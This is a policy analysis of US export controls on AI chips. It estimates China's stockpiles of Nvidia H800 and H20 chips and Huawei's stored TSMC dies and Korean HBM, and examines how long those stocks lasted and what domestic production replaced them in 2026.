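| Phase | H800 hours | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training, which shapes how it answers | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

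The Institute for Progress says the training took four months, which does not fit these figures. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is the total chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Buying the 2,048 chips at $25,000 each would have cost about $51 million.

V3 needed so few hours partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. That is 35 percent of what the chips could have done in that time at their 16-bit rating. DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

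The remaining problem was that sending data between servers would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek therefore scheduled the work so that each chip calculated on one batch while the data for another was in transit. It also limited how many servers each token's data could go to, and gave up 20 of each chip's processing blocks to manage the traffic. Much of this traffic ran over the network between servers, which Nvidia's changes to the H800 did not affect, so DeepSeek would probably have needed many of the same methods on H100s.

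### What the figure leaves out

The technical report's total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. For example, before using 8-bit arithmetic for V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, training them on about a trillion tokens. The total also excludes failed experiments, though DeepSeek reports that the final run never had to go back to an earlier saved version. The total does include 5,000 hours of post-training, although CSIS says it leaves out all post-training. But it excludes the hours spent making the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

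The costs left out of the figure could be several times larger than the figure itself. If the final run used 12 to 23 percent of research compute, the share Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole effort cost roughly $25 million to $45 million.

CSIS reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, as well as the 10,000 A100s. The A100s and H800s make up just under half of the combined rated speed. The estimate rests on anonymous industry sources, and the H100s would have been illegal to import. Heim and Huang mention a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. SemiAnalysis gives 50,000 as the total for H100s, H800s and H20s, so someone may have mistaken that total for the number of H800s.

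### Why both sides cite V3

Critics of the controls point to how little computing it took to train DeepSeek's V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, eleven times as many as V3. Llama performed about as well as V3 or worse. The paper concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a targeted country from developing models near the frontier. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, argues that the restrictions drove Chinese companies to become more efficient.

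Defenders of the controls reply that the H800 was legal and nearly as good as the H100. CSIS adds that American laboratories were also pursuing efficiency, and that China's progress should be compared with how far it would have got without the controls. RAND argues that if the H800 had been taken off the market sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s. At 6.7 H20s to one H800, it would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish training in the same 57 days.

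Both sides of the debate over export controls can cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence, because about 2,000 H800 chips were enough to train a model near the frontier in late 2024, and those chips had been legal to buy.

Remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, are better evidence that chips were a constraint. He said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS also cites him as saying that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same results, and attributes this to the use of H800s. The longer quotation in Heim and Huang supports that explanation less, because half of the fourfold gap comes from less efficient use of data, which the H800's slower links do not explain.

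### What these chips can still do in 2026

At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, 86 percent of the H800s bought in 2023 would still work three years later. But the A800s and H800s are now a small part of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total, including an estimate for rented Western computing, at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Even the upper figure of 360,000 for the A800s and H800s is 13 percent of that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers alone had brought in 660,000 by the end of 2025.

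The old chips can no longer keep a single company at the frontier of training. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 150 times as much computing as DeepSeek's V3 did. The 10,000 H800s that DeepSeek reportedly owns would need 4.6 years to complete such a run at V3's efficiency. They could repeat the V3 run in under two weeks if they ran as efficiently as the smaller cluster that trained it, so they remain useful for smaller models and for the experiments that precede a large run.

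The chips are also still good for inference. DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on H800s, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives an average output of 1,850 tokens a second per H800 in the stage that generates text. At that rate, 10,000 H800s would generate about 1.6 trillion tokens a day, though real output would be lower because some of them would have to process users' prompts instead.

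DeepSeek's V3 is the clearest case of a strong model trained on these chips. The evidence for R1 is mixed. The Institute for Progress says that DeepSeek relied mainly on H800s and H20s for both models, while some Chinese media claim that it used H100s for R1. It is unclear how far models released in 2026 still depend on the 2023 purchases, because developers often keep such details private, and one that used smuggled H100s would have good reason to say that they were H800s.

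## The H20 chips bought before April 2025

Nvidia released the H20 in the first half of 2024 as a legal replacement for the H800, and it kept Chinese companies supplied through the period covered by their 2023 forecasts. Nvidia sold China very few H20s after the licence requirement of April 2025, so the H20 is a better test than the older chips were of the argument that export controls will bite as stockpiles run down.

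### How the H20 stayed under the limits

From October 2023, BIS judged chips by their total processing performance (TPP) and their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. It no longer considered link speed and had never considered memory, so Nvidia could keep a chip's links and memory fast as long as it reduced the chip's processing speed.

RAND's ratio of 6.7 H20s to one H100 implies that the H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370. The main limit was 4,800, but some restrictions began at 2,400 for a chip as dense as the H20, so the H20 was just under the lower threshold.

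The memory figures below come from Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk that argued for restricting the chip.

| Measure | H20 | H100 | One million H20s match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 148 | 989 | 150,000 H100s |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.18 million H100s |
| Memory capacity, gigabytes | 96 | 80 | 1.2 million H100s |

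The usual H100-equivalent measure uses only the first row, so it understates the H20 by a factor of up to eight for work that depends on memory.

### Why the H20 is good at inference

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads from memory the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them 57 times a second and an H100 49 times, which limits how fast each can generate text for a single user. The H20's 18 percent lead is close to the 20 percent inference advantage that both Somala and the Institute for Progress report.

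The H20's slow cores matter little when it generates text. Somala estimates that a GPU uses about 10 percent of its rated speed for this task, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. Ten percent of an H100's rated speed is 99 trillion operations a second, or two-thirds of the H20's rated speed.

The H20's advantage over the H100 disappears in some kinds of inference. Processing a user's prompt favours the H100 because the chip handles the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation. Serving many users together also favours the H100, because the chip does more calculation each time it reads the parameters. DeepSeek's models use a method that shrinks the KV cache by more than 90 percent, and Somala expects this to make calculating speed the limit for short and medium-length texts. Long texts remain limited by memory even then. Reasoning models and AI agents produce a lot of long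 text, so the H20 suits them well.

KrASIA, in a report republished from Nikkei Asia, instead says the H20 has only 20 percent of an H100's inference capability, but cites no test for this number. It would be about right for processing prompts, though it is hard to reconcile with the bandwidth figures if it refers to generating text.

Fast inference also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are inference, and they can take up most of the chip-hours. If a company using H100s spent 80 percent of its chip-hours on the attempts and 20 percent on the adjustments, then on H20s every 80 hours of attempts would take 68 hours, and every 20 hours of adjustments would take 134. The whole job would need about twice as many chip-hours,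 so a million H20s would do the work of about 500,000 H100s, compared with 150,000 for the adjustments alone. A company that also owned H800s could use them for the adjustments and need fewer chip-hours.

### How many arrived before the licence requirement

SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, and Somala judges that most of them went to China. The Institute for Progress also put the number in China at roughly a million by spring 2025. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) gives the number only as "hundreds of thousands", but puts Nvidia's 2024 revenue from them at $12 billion to $15 billion. At about $12,300 each, the price implied by orders in early 2025, that revenue would equal 980,000 to 1.2 million chips, so a million is a reasonable figure for 2024.

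H20 orders grew sharply in early 2025. Liu reports in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of the chips in the first three months of the year. The Institute for Progress converts this to 1.3 million chips. One of KrASIA's sources valued the rush orders at more than $12 billion. Another said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May.

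KrASIA reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 for a US restriction, and quotes an executive at a large Chinese technology company as saying that every major company had been stockpiling. The companies were also buying to meet demand for computing, which jumped after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2025, Tencent began building DeepSeek's model into WeChat, its messaging app.

Accounts differ widely on how many of these chips arrived. Asia Times reported that Chinese companies received at least a million before shipments stopped. Citing Nikkei Asia, Klotz wrote in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* that the three companies had accumulated about a million. But Nikkei Asia reported that they had requested a million, and its source said deliveries fell short.

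Nvidia's accounts show $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that began in late January 2025, or about 380,000 chips at $12,000 to $12,300 each. Some of the rush orders may have arrived earlier in January, before the quarter began, but the companies probably still received little more than a third of what they had asked for. The figure of "at least a million" can be right only if it includes chips delivered in 2024.

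Only part of the quarter's $4.6 billion in H20 sales counts as early buying. Nvidia's H20 revenue averaged $3 billion to $3.75 billion a quarter in 2024, so the excess was $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion, or roughly 70,000 to 130,000 chips. If Nvidia had also shipped the $2.5 billion of H20s that the licence requirement blocked, the quarter's sales would have been about twice the 2024 average. The short notice in April therefore limited stockpiling much more than the year-long gap before the H800 ban did.

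According to Klotz, the US government said it was concerned about the H20's memory and link bandwidth and its possible use in supercomputers. The Institute for Progress had made the supercomputer argument shortly before. US rules already barred exports of such chips for supercomputers in China, and the institute calculated that a data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as a supercomputer. To comply, the buyers of 1.3 million chips would have had to split them among about 500 data centres.

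### The forecasts of a year's supply

Asia Times reported that several market analysts in the spring of 2025 expected the H20s to run out in about a year, which would mean the spring of 2026. TweakTown's *China prepares for its AI future without NVIDIA* relays a Financial Times report from the same spring that the large technology companies' stocks of Nvidia chips would last until early 2026. Switching to Chinese chips would take three to six months, so the companies had to start testing alternatives well before then.

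The companies seemed relaxed. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business told Nikkei Asia that both were "very calm" and still planned to build more data centres that year. Martin Lau of Tencent said the company had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models and could use other chips for inference. He had given investors a very similar training forecast in November 2023.

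The forecast that the chips would last a year is hard to reconcile with the deliveries. If a million H20s were a year's supply, 380,000 would last about four and a half months. Even if the companies had installed none of them by 9 April, they would have run out in late August 2025. For the supply to last a full year, the companies would have needed another 620,000 H20s in storage from 2024, more than half of what they bought that year. Or they might have planned to install fewer than a million chips a year. The analysts may also have believed the report that a million chips had just arrived, which would account exactly for their estimate.

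Somala wrote that export controls on AI hardware typically take one to two years to have their full effect, and longer for chips used in inference. For training, that puts the full effect of the H20 restriction between April 2026 and April 2027. He gave no upper limit for inference, the H20's main use, so that part of his forecast cannot be proved wrong.

### What Nvidia sold to China afterwards

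The United States reversed its policy in July 2025, three months after imposing the licence requirement. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 Sales Restart Sparks Buzz* (2025) reported that ByteDance and Tencent immediately applied to buy H20s. It also cited a Chinese report that the sales would mainly clear chips Nvidia had already made. Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge in the spring for unsold H20s and commitments to suppliers.

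The US government granted licences in August, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased (Capital Brief quotes her remarks and Nvidia's filing). But according to Brookings, the Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Reuters reported that Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted Nvidia to fill their orders, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes*.

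Nvidia sold a small number of H20s after the reversal, contrary to Brookings' claim that it sold none. Its annual report shows about $60 million of revenue under the August licences by late January 2026. That revenue represents around 5,000 chips, less than half a percent of what Chinese companies had ordered a year before. About $50 million of it came in the quarter to October 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's filing for that quarter. TrendForce reports that Kress said large orders never came, and blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China.

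The table shows Nvidia's quarterly sales of data-centre AI chips to China. Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, H20 and H200.

| Quarter ended | Sales of AI chips to China |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| 27 July 2025 | No H20s |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s |
| 25 January 2026 | About $10 million of H20s |
| April 2026 | No H200s, according to Brookings |
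| July 2026 | None assumed in Nvidia's outlook |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips |

The January 2026 figure is approximate because it is the difference between two rounded totals. In 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, but Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* notes that he was counting only direct sales.

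Sales then resumed, and came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The company's earlier outlook had assumed nothing from China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that Nvidia did not disclose how much of the $2.4 billion came from H200s. In November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its outlook included no such sales. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

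Nvidia's total revenue from China looks much healthier than the table, and is easy to misread. Counting customers by the location of their headquarters, Nvidia's *Segment Information* gives the following totals for China, including Hong Kong:

| Year ended | Revenue from customers based in China |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion |

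H20s account for less than $4.7 billion of the last figure. The other $15 billion includes products that the controls do not cover, and it can include chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad, since Nvidia warns that the shipping location may differ from the customer's headquarters. Fortune (2025) reports $2.8 billion for the quarter to July 2025, when no H20s went to China, so the uncontrolled products alone bring in substantial revenue.

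Nvidia also switched from billing address to headquarters when assigning revenue to countries, starting in the quarter to October 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). In the year to January 2025, China supplied $17 billion of revenue by billing address, about 13 percent of the total, compared with $25 billion by headquarters. A rise or fall between an earlier billing figure and a headquarters figure may therefore reflect only the change in method.

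### Whether the stored chips ran out

Unlike the forecasts of 2023, these were followed by a real interruption in supply. From April 2025 until the summer of 2026, Nvidia sold China almost no data-centre AI chips directly. If the forecasts were right, the companies should have had few uninstalled chips left by early 2026.

The best evidence on storage concerns ByteDance, and it suggests that the stock lasted longer than the delivery figures imply. At a rate of a million a year, the H20s should have run out in August 2025. *Bytedance Reportedly Tops Chinese Nvidia Chip Buyers* (Gill, 2025) relays a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that ByteDance still had a large inventory of Nvidia chips in November and that Chinese regulators had forbidden it to install them in new data centres. ByteDance was reportedly the largest Chinese buyer that year, so other companies may have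 had less in reserve.

None of the three companies appears to have published a count of its uninstalled H20s for early 2026, so the predicted date can't be confirmed or ruled out. The date had probably stopped mattering, at least for ByteDance, because the company was barred from putting Nvidia chips in its new data centres and needed another supply for them however many H20s it had left.

Chinese chips were the obvious substitute. The Institute for Progress cites a figure that puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance, so a company would need two to replace one H20. Brookings reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. KrASIA's sources said Chinese companies also planned to buy Nvidia chips outside China and set up overseas subsidiaries. Alibaba already had data centres in 13 other countries. The H200 arrived too late to cover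 an early-2026 shortage. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by August, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026).

Any shortage of H20s after August 2025 is weak evidence that US controls bite, because by then Nvidia had licences to sell the chips and the main obstacle was the Chinese government. The US restriction directly caused about four months of lost supply, but its indirect effect may be larger. Brookings argues that the Chinese authorities rejected Nvidia's chips because the United States had shown that it could cut off the supply at any time. If so, the controls also reduced Chinese developers' computing power indirectly, through a decision that the Chinese government could reverse.

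Most of the H20s already in data centres still work. If China received about 1.4 million by April 2025 and 5 percent fail each year, nearly 1.3 million are left in November 2026. Their computing power equals that of only about 190,000 H100s, a small part of the national total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents. But generating text also depends on memory bandwidth, and they have more of it than 1.4 million H100s.

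## Huawei's stock of Taiwanese-made dies and Korean memory

By the end of 2024 Huawei had large stocks of logic dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from South Korea. Its Ascend AI chips need both, and Huawei could not legally buy more of either abroad. Huawei can use each die or memory stack only once, while a finished chip such as Nvidia's H20 can run for years after it is installed. Huawei's stocks are therefore a more direct test than Nvidia's chips of whether export controls have more effect as stockpiles run down.

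### How TSMC came to make dies for Huawei

In 2020, US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC, whose factories in Taiwan are covered because their machines contain US technology. Huawei got around the restrictions through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that placed the orders with TSMC. Huawei obtained about $500 million of silicon wafers this way, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025). Each wafer yields dozens of dies. TSMC stopped making and selling the die after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, analysed one in October 2024. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict.

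Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim of RAND put the number at nearly 3 million, as South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reports, and SemiAnalysis gives 2.9 million. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the officials gave only a minimum. But Heim counted dies that matched Sophgo's design and said only that they had probably reached Huawei. The higher figure, about 2.9 million, is the better estimate of what TSMC made and the most that Huawei is likely to have received.

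### How Chinese companies bought the memory

Chinese companies began buying more HBM in early 2024, when most of them could still do so legally. Daily Sabah's *Chinese firms stock high-end Samsung chips amid pending US curbs* (2024), a Reuters report, says that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling it, and that China supplied about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Only two other companies made HBM in quantity. Micron, an American company, had stopped selling it to China in 2023, and SK Hynix of South Korea had sold its entire output for 2024. Samsung had HBM to spare because it had struggled to sell it to makers of Western AI chips. Most Chinese buyers wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the most advanced HBM.

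BIS announced the HBM ban on 2 December 2024 in a rule that took effect that day, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of them in the month between announcement and enforcement, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

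Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. SemiAnalysis says Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. CSIS describes Huawei's purchases as legal but adds that Huawei may have used shell companies. Selling HBM to most Chinese companies was legal at the time, but it is less clear that selling memory meant for Huawei was.

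The 13 million figure appears to come from SemiAnalysis alone. Epoch AI uses the same number rather than its own count. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a full year of planned production, which gives some independent support for a large stock.

The 7 million figure is less certain. It implies that Samsung shipped about 240,000 stacks a day for 29 days. If Samsung had shipped its other 4.4 million stacks evenly over the previous eleven months, December's shipments would have been more than 17 times the average for those months, which would have been possible only by emptying its warehouses. SemiAnalysis also describes the rush as lasting the whole quarter, so some of the 7 million stacks may have shipped in October and November.

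SemiAnalysis sells its data and argues publicly for tighter controls. Its paying customers give it a reason to be accurate, but most readers can't check the data behind its totals.

### What the teardowns found

In March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputed CSIS's account of the dies. It said that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, made the processors for the Ascend 910B and 910C, that the 910C had only one compute die, and that TSMC's dies were for the original Ascend 910. If so, Huawei's TSMC dies would not have affected how many 910Cs it could make.

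SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, and that every one contained TSMC dies. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had since taken apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies in them. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies the memory as HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix.

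According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. That is consistent with the die coming from a stock bought before the cut-off. SemiAnalysis mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but could not verify it. The teardowns establish where the parts in a few chips came from, but they don't show how many Ascend chips contained SMIC dies instead.

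### How many chips the parts could make

An Ascend 910C contains two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. The older 910B uses half as many of each. CSIS's sources said only about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. The last row of the table assumes that a failed package wastes all its parts.

| | TSMC dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 2.9 million | 13 million |
| Needed for one 910C | 2 | 8 |
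| 910Cs possible if every package works | 1.45 million | 1.63 million |
| 910Cs possible if one package in four fails | 1.09 million | 1.22 million |

With CSIS's minimum of 2 million dies, Huawei could make a million 910Cs, or 750,000 after packaging failures.

Huawei had to share the table's 13 million memory stacks with other Chinese companies, which Epoch AI assumes took a fifth of them. Both Ascend models use four stacks per die, so the remaining 10.4 million stacks are enough for only 2.6 million dies. TSMC supplied 2.9 million, so on this assumption Huawei would run out of memory first, even without any dies from SMIC. If Huawei had all 13 million stacks, they would be enough for 3.25 million dies and the TSMC dies would run out first, but SMIC could make up the difference of 350,000.

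### What was left at the end of 2025

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the chips shipped in those two years contained about 1.97 million dies and 7.9 million stacks of memory. The amount of memory left depends on how many packages failed and how much of the stock Huawei received.

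| Huawei's share of the 13 million stacks | Packages that failed | Stacks used by the end of 2025 | Stacks left | 910Cs they could still make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | 640,000 |
| All | One in five | 9.8 million | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 80 percent | One in five | 9.8 million | 0.6 million | 60,000 |
| 80 percent | One in four | 10.5 million | None | None |

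SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. Its published figures support that date only if many packages failed and other companies took a large share of the memory. Both are plausible, but without those losses Huawei would have had enough HBM for 640,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 more 910Cs assumes the same share and failure rate as the table's estimate of 60,000. It is higher mainly because Epoch AI subtracts only the chips made from late 2024 onwards. That makes sense if Huawei made its earlier chips with memory from outside the 13 million stacks, but SemiAnalysis does not say when the first of those stacks arrived.

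The production estimates are uncertain. SemiAnalysis rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascends as far too low. Particle.news, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says Huawei aimed to double 910C production to about 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate. If the 300,000 figure is right, and the other assumptions in the table's third row hold, Huawei entered 2026 with enough memory for about 410,000 more 910Cs, rather than 60,000. Epoch AI's total of 800,000 Ascends for 2025 is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's, but Epoch AI takes other inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates may not be independent.

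If SemiAnalysis's production figures are right, these parts gave China more computing power than the A800s and H800s or the H20s did. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 910Cs, is rated at 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so each 910C equals about 0.79 of an H100. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 comes to about 780,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the highest estimate for the A800s and H800s. Some of the chips may have contained SMIC dies, and Huawei's weaker software reduces their practical performance.

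### When the parts were expected to run out

CSIS's sources expected the memory to last at least a year, until the end of 2025 or later. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that the foreign HBM would run out by the end of that year and the TSMC dies by June 2026. A year later, Epoch AI's model showed Huawei using up the stockpiled memory during 2026.

Part of the difference comes from memory that reached China after the ban. SemiAnalysis alleged in April 2025 that two companies were exploiting the exemption for HBM inside slow chips. It said CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung's HBM in China, was shipping HBM2E to the chip-design company Faraday. Faraday then had another company package the memory with a cheap logic die, using solder so weak that buyers in China could easily remove the memory. CoAsia's revenue had risen sharply since the start of 2025. By September, SemiAnalysis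 believed the trade had stopped, because revenues had returned to normal.

Epoch AI assumes that the two companies' extra revenue came from selling smuggled memory at $15 per gigabyte. It estimates that Huawei used enough of this memory in 2025 to leave stockpiled HBM for another 150,000 910Cs, raising the number Huawei could make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch AI calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative.

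Epoch AI estimates 910C production through 2025 at 610,000. At that annual rate, memory for 280,000 chips would last until mid-June 2026 and memory for 430,000 until mid-September. If Epoch AI is right, SemiAnalysis's date was five to nine months too early. But Epoch AI calculated its figure from purchases and estimated production, not from an inspection of Huawei's stores, so it doesn't prove that the memory has run out.

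SemiAnalysis reports that during trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for chipmaking lithography machines or more access to TSMC. These requests suggest that memory was scarce, but they don't show when.

The TSMC dies probably ran out too, but this is harder to confirm from outside Huawei. If one package in five fails, making 430,000 910Cs takes almost 1.1 million dies. SemiAnalysis's production estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply that only about 440,000 of the 2.9 million TSMC dies would be left, even if Huawei had used no others. SMIC would then have to supply more than 600,000 by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis forecast that dies would no longer limit Ascend production by the end of 2025, so it expected SMIC to manage this easily. Once SMIC can replace TSMC's dies, running out of them need not reduce Huawei's production.

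The stockpiled Korean memory is harder to replace. Huawei cannot use it in the most capable version of its new Ascend 950, which needs faster memory in larger stacks. Despite the shortage, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, with half of the 2026 chips made without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### What the gap before enforcement cost

By SemiAnalysis's figures, China received almost as much memory in the month between the controls' announcement and enforcement as Huawei used in all of 2025. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that month, December 2024. Huawei used 7.3 million in 2025, of which 5.8 million were in chips it shipped and the rest were lost in packages that failed.

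Without the December shipments, China would have had 6 million stacks. If Huawei received 80 percent of them and used 2.5 million for its 2024 chips, it would have entered 2025 with about 2.3 million. At its actual rate of use, these would have lasted until late April. With the December shipments, the same calculation gives late January 2026, so one month's notice postponed the shortage by about nine months.

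The delay probably added at most 7 million stacks to China's stock. Buyers had known since the summer that a ban was likely, and without the extra month they might have bought more in the autumn. If some of the 7 million shipped before December, more of the stockpiling was due to the leaks and less to the grace period. China would still have had the other 6 million stacks under an immediate ban.

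Morgan Lewis explains that grace periods give companies time to adjust to new controls. A grace period is harder to justify for HBM, because only three companies make it. BIS could have notified them directly, as it notified Nvidia when it restricted the A100 in 2022 and the H20 in 2025. The short notice kept last-minute purchases of the H20 small. But two of the three HBM manufacturers are South Korean, so a sudden ban would have risked a dispute with an ally.

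CSIS blames a slow process within the US government. It compares the outcome to debating a surprise attack and then "attacking without the surprise".

Allies can also give Chinese companies time to stockpile, even when the United States acts at once. SemiAnalysis says that Japan and the Netherlands often follow US restrictions on chipmaking equipment six months later or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the time to order years' worth of machines. The threat of a restriction can prompt stockpiling too. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it. The United States had still not done so by September 2025, so CXMT could keep buying more.

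These cases suggest that governments should agree on a date with the countries that make a product before the plan becomes public, then stop sales on the day they announce the rule. BIS could still license individual shipments already under contract. But stopping sales sooner would not have kept the TSMC dies from Huawei, because the ban on supplying Huawei was already in force when Sophgo placed its orders, and TSMC's checks on Sophgo failed to reveal that the dies were for Huawei.

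## What China can produce once the imported parts are gone

Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. That will reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers only if Chinese factories can't make up for the loss, and they have already made up for part of it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

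### The chips Huawei is making in 2026

Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could get from each source and which chip could use it. The last column below shows each chip count multiplied by the chip's rated speed relative to an H100, which is about 0.5 for the new Ascend 950 and 0.79 for the older 910C.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
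| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Without any foreign memory, Huawei would make 990,000 chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 500,000 H100s. In 2025, when it relied almost entirely on foreign memory, it made about 800,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 575,000 H100s. So without the imports, Huawei would make more chips than the year before, but their total computing power would be about 13 percent lower.

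Half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million total comes from a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 chips. Epoch AI notes that its total matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal, but that isn't independent confirmation if both numbers come from the same plan. Shipment counts are a better check. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026. Huawei would need to ship 62 percent more in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That is possible, since the 950DT was due only in the last quarter, but it leaves little room for delay.

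### What the forecast of a collapse missed

A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had expected production to fall sharply. They forecast that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. They wrote that without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, and Nvidia would have "effectively 0 competition in China" once the stockpiled memory ran out. According to IDC, Huawei shipped nearly twice as many chips in six months as they had forecast for the whole year, although some of those chips may have been made in 2025 or with smuggled memory.

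The forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips. But Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's capacity, so both could easily be wrong for the same reason.

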